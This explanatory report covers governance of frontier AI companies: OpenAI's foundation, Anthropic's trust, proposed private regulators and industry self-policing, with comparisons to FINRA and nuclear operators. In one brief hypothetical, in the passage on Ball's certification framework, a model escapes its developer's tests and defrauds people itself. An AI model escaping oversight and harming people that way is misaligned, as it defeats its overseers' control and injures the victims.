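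For AI, Komaitis wants evaluation institutes in many countries, working to common standards so that a test in Nairobi is comparable with one in London. The institutes would need accreditation, safe ways to share sensitive findings, and controlled access to AI companies' models. Such a network could spot problems that one central body would miss, such as failures in languages its staff do not speak. No single government or company could capture the whole network.

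Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet was, and this matters most for access to models. Networks followed the IETF's standards because they needed to connect with one another. An AI company can sell its model without letting an institute in Nairobi examine it, so the institutes would depend on the company's goodwill unless a law or a large customer required the tests.

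## Can a foundation or trust control an AI company?

A foundation or trust can control an AI company on paper if the company's charter lets it choose most of the directors. This gives it a right it can use against the company's wishes, which a testing institute lacks. Two frontier AI companies have such arrangements. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. It is much less certain that either body would win a serious dispute. In 2023 OpenAI's staff and investors forced its non-profit board to reverse a decision within days, and Anthropic's founders may be able to overrule the trust if enough employees side with them.

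### How control works without most of the shares

A company's directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and vote on its largest decisions. Shareholders normally elect the directors with one vote per share, so whoever holds most of the shares picks the whole board. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it noted that shareholders can also remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. All of this pushes directors to put shareholders' returns first.

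A body with few shares, or none, can take over part of this role in four steps:

1. The company writes a special class of share into its charter. The share may carry no right to dividends.
2. The charter lets the holder of that share elect a certain number of directors. If the number is more than half, those directors can outvote the rest.
3. The holder can also remove the directors it elected. Without this right, a director could ignore the holder until the next election.
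4. The charter forbids changes to the special share unless its holder agrees. Otherwise the other shareholders could simply vote it away.

A foundation or trust that can appoint a company's directors cannot give the company orders. Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, whoever appointed them, and must use their own judgement. A trustee who wants to delay a product must therefore persuade the directors or replace them with people who agree.

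The directors' duties also limit what they can do for the public. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who gave up a large profit purely to protect strangers would be in a weak legal position. Directors of a public benefit corporation are much safer, since weighing the public purpose is part of their job. But the law does not specify how to strike the balance, and they can usually defend releasing a product as easily as holding it back. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less.

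### OpenAI and the crisis of November 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, so that its researchers would not have to earn a return for anyone. Donations covered only a small part of the cost of training large models. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. The non-profit's board controlled the new arm, and the investors got no votes. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

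On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need anyone's consent, and Microsoft learned of the decision only just before the public did. Investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

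People still disagree about the directors' motives. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that they reportedly acted partly out of concern about safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review for the new board instead attributed their decision to a breakdown in trust. Former directors testified in court in 2026 that Altman had misled them. The two explanations are related, because a board cannot judge whether a model is safe if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it.

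Nobody seriously disputed the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, who could move to Microsoft, which already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The directors also weakened their position by explaining almost nothing in public. A detailed account of their reasons might have kept some employees on their side, so the episode does not prove that a non-profit board would always lose such a dispute. But much of an AI company's value lies in the skills of people who can resign within a week, which makes it harder to control than a company whose value lies in factories or patents.

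### The OpenAI Foundation since October 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the non-profit's control. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants. But OpenAI is a Delaware non-profit with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states could have gone to court to stop the change. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. In October both agreed, on conditions, not to object to a restructuring.

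OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the shares. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion. A funding round in March 2026 valued the whole company at $852 billion, which would make a 26% stake worth about $220 billion. The foundation can fund grants from this wealth, but its control over the company comes from separate rights.

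The OpenAI Foundation's most important power is that it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them. Its Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to the company's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The attorneys general added a condition that goes further than the usual rule for public benefit corporations. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

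According to Stokel-Walker, a group of OpenAI employees assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he has designated, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee intervenes only if it objects, which requires it to hear about the problem in time.

The arrangement's weakest part is that nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Altman was on both when the new structure began. Directors who have approved a release as members of the company's board are unlikely to condemn it as members of the foundation's. Aprill thinks money is also a danger, since "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The overlap's one real advantage is that the directors know what the company is doing. A foundation board made up only of outsiders would depend on what managers chose to tell it, which is what the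 directors complained about in 2023.

As a compromise, the attorneys general barred Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, from sitting on the company's board but allowed him to attend its meetings. They gave the foundation a year to find at least one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also observes the company's board without a vote. Kolter and Christiano can now learn what the company's directors know without having approved any of the company's plans, but the foundation's other directors can easily outvote them.

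Private citizens have had little success enforcing OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk, who had donated to the original non-profit, sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and on 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him. The restructuring stands, and the two attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to hold the foundation to its purpose. But they are elected politicians with many other duties, and future holders of the offices may care less about AI. The terms could also change. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Gioino that OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general for a new agreement if the structure got in the way of selling shares to the public.

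### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started an ordinary business with investors, which they registered as a public benefit corporation. They then added a trust, which Anthropic justified by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people who took no part in it. Customers and suppliers can negotiate price and terms with a company, but a member of the public who might be harmed by a dangerous AI system cannot. Anthropic expected AI to create unusually large externalities, and it thought public-benefit status was not enough because it permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to anyone on the public's behalf. Anthropic intended the trust to provide that accountability.

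The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. It holds the company's Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called this arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

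The trust had four trustees in late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah is the only one left of the original five. Another of the five, Christiano, is now at the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. That seems fair, because the trustees are well equipped to notice when a large institution is going wrong, but none made their name in AI, and they would need outside help to settle a technical argument about whether a model is dangerous.

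In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust would gain its seats in stages and elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust reached a majority in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May another of its directors, the technology executive Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. The vacancy left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, and Anthropic's charter lets the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had its majority for little more than a month, and for at least the next four months Amodei could have cast the deciding vote in a dispute over his own plans. The trustees could have restored their majority by choosing a director.

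The trust has a few powers besides appointing directors. Anthropic must notify it before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or completing a deal in which a majority of the shares change hands. The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders, and the trustees write a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

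### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left itself a way to change it, reasoning that few people design something like this correctly on the first attempt. The trustees can agree on changes with the board or with the other shareholders. If the trustees refuse, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without them, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains seats.

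Outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without knowing the exact numbers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Loops later worked through the company's charter and found nothing that lets other shareholders override the trust. Even converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. In Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), published four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the reporter Theo Francis also complained that the rules were undisclosed.

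*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains who can enforce it. The company can sue if the trustees neglect their duties, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. But the trust is meant to restrain these same parties, so they have strong reason to sue trustees who interfere too much and very little reason to sue those who do nothing.

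The balance of power shifted again when Anthropic prepared to go public. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gave the details. The shares began trading on 19 November.

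A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds a single Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Like the trust's share, it carries no right to profit. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, and partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own only about a tenth of the AI company's stock, and they have pledged to give away 80% of that.

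A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in proportion to the public shareholders' votes. The founders' majority begins to lapse once fewer than three of them or their successors remain in the group. Anthropic describes the founders in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan. But they also manage Anthropic and own much of it, so their voting company is not a stewardship body in the sense used here.

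Gioino's June headline described a safety mission that Wall Street could veto, because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The new shares make that very hard for outside investors to do alone. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees' power over the managers depends partly on those managers' consent.

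| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the company | 26% | None |
| Who chooses its own members | Its existing directors | Its existing trustees |
| Company directors it appoints | All of them | Four of seven |
| Who can remove those directors | The foundation | The trust, or a supermajority of shareholders that ends the trust |
| Who can amend the arrangement | The foundation and the company, with the attorneys general's agreement on the terms they set | The trustees together with the board or shareholders, or a supermajority of shareholders alone |
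| Who can enforce the body's duties | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders |
| Direct power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None |

### A dispute over delaying a model

Suppose each company has finished a model that would bring in $1 billion a month. Some of its safety staff want three more months of testing, but the chief executive wants to release the model now because a rival is about to launch something similar.

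At OpenAI, Altman approves the release and Kolter's committee orders a halt. The committee has explicit authority to do this even though the model passed the company's own tests. If managers went ahead, the foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they would already have discussed the release. If they agreed with Altman, they could pressure the committee or try to change its membership, and the attorneys general would have to decide whether to step in. If they backed the committee, the foundation would bear about a quarter of any fall in the company's value. Employees could again threaten to leave, though they would probably accept a three-month delay more readily than the dismissal of their chief executive.

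At Anthropic, nobody outside the management has a comparable power to stop a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such a decision to the board. The trustees would first advise a delay. If that failed, they could ask the directors they had elected to put the delay to a vote. If four such directors agreed, the board would vote 4 to 3 for the delay and Amodei would have to comply. With one seat empty, the vote could be 3 to 3, and Amodei might be able to break the tie. If the trust's directors preferred to release the model, the trustees could replace them, but would need to find willing candidates within days. The trustees had recently left a seat empty for months.

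The outcome would depend mostly on the founders. If they supported the delay, public shareholders could do little except sell. If they opposed it, they could try to win over enough employees to overrule the trust, but organising a vote takes time, and a short delay might be over before the votes were counted. Anthropic has held back a profitable model before, when it limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking capabilities, but the company's managers made that decision themselves, and the trust has never had to force one on them.

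OpenAI's foundation can therefore restrain its company more directly than Anthropic's trustees, who can act only through other people. But the people who control the foundation have closer ties to OpenAI than the trustees have to Anthropic.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case against strong guardians

In a 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, compared the two AI companies with the ice-cream maker. They define "mission guardians" as people inside a for-profit company who can override its investors for the sake of a mission. According to Gioino, they argue that such people can hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians intended.

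When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. Seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in Unilever in response. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company a permanent right to keep selling the ice cream, despite the board's decision.

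Relations between Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent board never recovered. Unilever dismissed the brand's chief executive, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit in protest. Unilever then spun off its whole ice-cream business. At the end of 2025 the new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, announced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified the independent board's chair.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. In 2023 the directors dismissed Altman because they did not trust him to run the company. He is still in charge, but the directors who worried most about safety and many of the safety researchers are gone. Fried thinks OpenAI's restructuring has not fixed the problem, because its foundation is hardly more constrained than the old board was. He expects no trouble from the current directors, whom he describes as Altman's choices, but says the rules also have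 to work for their successors.

He prefers Anthropic's design because investors can end the trust. Trustees who know this will push the company in their direction but stop before they provoke a revolt. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left senior positions at OpenAI to start their own AI companies, gave neither company any guardians.

The Ben & Jerry's case is good evidence that guardians lose when they fight an owner who controls everything else. It is weaker evidence of what the dispute cost investors. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week of the dispute and more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever also warned about rising costs in that first week, and six months later it upset investors with a bid for another company's consumer-health business, so the dispute can explain only part of the fall.

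The claim about backfiring also requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI's safety researchers might have left anyway as the company grew more commercial, and nobody knows what the old board would have achieved by keeping quiet.

Fried and the trust's safety-minded critics agree about how the trust works, but Fried values the investors' override because it keeps guardians moderate, while the critics think it suggests that the trust is powerless. Fried's argument is convincing for a guardian whose job is to influence ordinary decisions, because if trustees can be reckless without consequence, some eventually will be. It fits less well with the job Anthropic described in 2023, when it said it needed the trust mainly for extreme events. In such an event, the most important decisions would be the ones that cost investors the most, so investors would most want to overturn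 them.

### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, which is too few to support a general rule. Their count depends on a narrow definition. Foundations and trusts have controlled large companies in northern Europe for generations. At the German engineering firm Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital, while a separate trust has nearly all the votes. Denmark has more than a thousand foundations that own businesses. The best known control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Usually a founder gave the foundation a controlling stake and instructions to look after the company and spend the surplus on good causes. A government agency supervises these foundations.

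Companies owned by foundations seem to do fine, although economists used to expect them to do badly because nobody in charge of them gets rich from good results. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) found that listed Danish companies under foundations performed at least as well as other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, reported that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer.

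The survival result needs careful interpretation. Founders rarely set up a foundation to own a struggling business, so these companies were stronger than average to begin with. Many foundations are also instructed never to sell. Because the statistics can count a takeover as the end of a company, a company whose foundation refuses all offers will look durable whether or not it is well run. The performance result is harder to explain away, although it may also partly reflect which companies founders chose to give to foundations.

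Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided some of these problems by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), they studied 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured each foundation's distance from the company's management, for example whether the two boards had different members. The companies with more distance were more profitable. Their explanation is that more distant directors view the company as an outside owner would and judge its managers by results. The study shows a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to afford separate boards. Still, the finding counts against OpenAI's overlapping boards and suggests the attorneys general were right to ask for some directors who sit only on the foundation's board.

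These studies measure whether foundations are good owners of a business, not whether a foundation has ever stopped its company from selling something profitable and harmful. The Carlsberg Foundation has used money from the brewery to support science since the nineteenth century, but it has not stopped the brewery from selling beer.

The 2025 dispute that led Novo Nordisk's chair and independent directors to leave shows how quickly a foundation can act when it has the votes. The company had been losing ground in weight-loss drugs to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak the year before. The board, led by Helge Lund, wanted to add a few new directors and keep some continuity, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted much more change. The directors announced their departure on 21 October, and shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on 14 November. The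 foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, then headed both boards, which is the opposite of what Hansmann and Thomsen's findings would support.

The foundation won in 24 days, whereas OpenAI's directors had lost in four days. Much of a drug company's value lies in patents, factories and approved medicines, which the company keeps when employees leave, and no rival was offering to hire the whole staff. The foundation also wanted to make the company more successful, so employees and other investors stood to gain if it succeeded. An AI steward that wanted to delay a profitable model would be asking employees and investors to accept a loss.

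## Can private bodies set and enforce safety standards?

A foundation that slows down one AI company may only cause that company to lose customers to its rivals. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that it saw little sense in "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A private body that set safety standards for the whole industry could avoid this problem, because every company would face the same delay.

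Private bodies in several industries have written good rules and run thorough inspections, but they have had more trouble making companies obey. Those that succeeded usually had the support of a government agency, and a company that refused to cooperate could lose its licence or its insurance. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has no such backing so far.

### Regulatory markets

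In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each regulated company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later.

Suppose a government decides that self-driving cars may cause at most one serious injury per 10 million miles. One licensed regulator might test each model on a closed track, while another might monitor data from cars on the road. Carmakers would pick whichever regulator cost them less. If the cars under one regulator kept exceeding the limit, the government could suspend that regulator's licence, and its clients would have to hire another. A carmaker that hired no regulator could not sell cars.

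This approach is attractive because officials only need to know how to count injuries, not how to make a car safe. England and Wales regulate lawyers in a similar way, with a public board overseeing several approved regulators.

Counting works much less well for the worst harms people fear from AI, because they are rare or have never happened. After five years without a catastrophe, a government could not tell a careful regulator from a lucky one. It could judge regulators by near misses or test results instead, but choosing the right tests takes technical knowledge that officials were not supposed to need.

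### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws on Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. An AI developer could earn certification from one of these bodies by meeting its published safety and security standards and passing an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

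If a criminal used a certified model to defraud pensioners, for example, the victims could sue the criminal, but they could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the model had instead escaped from the developer's own tests and committed the fraud itself, the victims could sue the developer. The private body could withdraw the certificate of a developer that broke its rules, and the commission could withdraw the licence of a private body that overlooked violations.

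Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to other basic technologies. Phone companies do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud, and electricity companies are not responsible for what customers do with the power. Without such protection, Ball argues, judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real rules for frontier AI, in whatever order cases happened to reach them. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half the money awarded in American injury cases.

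The comparison with phones is weaker when the AI supplies the skill behind the crime, because a phone line doesn't give its user the skill to break into a bank's computers. Victims of AI misuse would also lose a claim against the only party likely to have any money. Ball suggests softer versions, such as removing the protection when damage exceeds $500 million, or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise.

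How many developers would seek certification depends on how much they fear being sued. If courts would dismiss most misuse cases anyway, developers would lose little by refusing certification and the liability protection that comes with it. The protection is most attractive to developers when victims would otherwise have good claims, which is also when the public gives up the most.

California has considered both approaches. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which was close to Ball's design. The attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against claims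 for injury and property damage. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill. A Senate committee declined to advance it in May 2025, and it did not pass that year.

The leading bills in Congress would create a public regulator instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under discussion in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would set up an office in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

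### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

An industry self-regulatory organisation is the private design closest to being built. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money because talented staff and large-scale testing are expensive.

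Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan would have put the new body under federal oversight, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

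On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead with an AI safety group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and specify what the companies must do to keep their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but several members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

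The Authority would also decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore need evaluation. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open models, although later rounds could include them if their models became capable enough. This leaves a serious gap, because anyone can modify an open model after release, and a standard that covers only the three companies most willing to accept one does little about the others.

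Nobody has said what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. It could presumably expel a member that released a model that had failed a test, and the company might lose some business customers because of the publicity, but it could keep selling the model. The working group had discussed several well-known people for the Authority's senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation, though some of them had not yet been asked. As of early December 2026, the companies had not announced the Authority's launch.

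### The White House pact

On 29 September, five days after The Information's story, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the voluntary accord under which, Trump said, the companies would police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. The accord therefore covers two companies whose leaders had opposed the federal version of the standards body.

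Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls" and hire an independent auditor to check whether they work. It also promised to create a board committee to study the reports from internal and outside auditors. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of appointing about ten people to oversee the effort. Some companies were already doing part of what they promised.

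The accord does not set a common standard for the controls. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that this lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could write itself an easy rule, follow it fully and get a good report from its auditor. A company that hired no auditor would break a promise to the president, which might have other consequences, but it would not break the law.

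Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline makes it easy to check which developers have hired an auditor, but not whether the audits are good.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a company loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The government sets outcomes; private regulators write the detailed rules | A licensed regulator of the company's choice | The right to operate |
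| Ball's framework | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies, with yearly audits | Protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| Standards Authority | The Authority | Auditors it certifies, and perhaps the Authority itself | Undecided |
| White House pact | Each company | An auditor the company hires | Nothing under the law |

### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects their books, licenses their brokers and punishes misconduct with fines, suspensions and bans. Its member firms fund it. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and other failures, its largest penalty at the time.

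Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm facing a large fine cannot avoid it by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

The SEC has also had to correct the NASD itself, which ran the Nasdaq stock market and was supposed to police it. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the market, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance.

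FINRA and its predecessors also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. They inspected the brokerage of Bernard Madoff, who had held senior posts at the NASD, for years without discovering that his investment business was a sham. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that it had not properly followed up repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, who sold billions of dollars of fraudulent deposits. The SEC also missed both frauds for years, so these cases don't show that a government agency would have done better.

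*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's public records and found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a history of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

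The law also limits how closely a new body can copy FINRA. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution restricts how much government power a private body can use on its own. If Congress made the Standards Authority compulsory, a federal agency would probably have to review the Authority's most severe punishments before they took effect.

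### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes engineers borrowed from other companies, watches the staff at work, and INPO then grades the plant.

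Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO used embarrassment. INPO did not publish the grades, but it revealed them at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives. Executives with excellent plants received praise in front of everyone, and those with bad plants had to be in the room when their peers found out.

The executives cared about one another's plants because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. By law, if an accident at one reactor costs more than its own insurance covers, the owners of the other reactors must help pay, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with better grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires owners to have insurance.

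Peer pressure still sometimes failed. INPO spent years criticising the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

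American nuclear plants improved greatly in these decades. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, usually because something had gone wrong. By 2010 a typical reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 91% in 2010.

INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants into competitive electricity markets raised their performance by about 10%. INPO's inspectors, like the NRC's, also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, so the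 public has little chance to judge its work.

AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's incentives, since a disaster at one of them would probably bring strict laws for all. But most electric utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost nothing by letting other utilities' engineers inspect their plants. An AI company that let its rivals inspect an unreleased model would give away its most valuable secrets, so the Standards Authority would need its own staff or independent testers. It would also have no equivalent of the NRC's power to shut down a plant. An insurer could supply some of this power if large AI companies had to buy cover, as reactor owners do.

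### Why American auditors lost the right to police themselves

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors. Until 2002, American auditors of listed companies mostly supervised themselves. Every three years, each large accounting firm had another accounting firm review its work. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, monitored these reviews. In 2000, when the board planned a special investigation into whether auditors were too close to their clients, the profession's main association refused to fund it.

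The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. An auditor in that position risks losing a great deal of money if it challenges its client. Deloitte, a rival firm, had just given Andersen's procedures a favourable report in Andersen's regular peer review.

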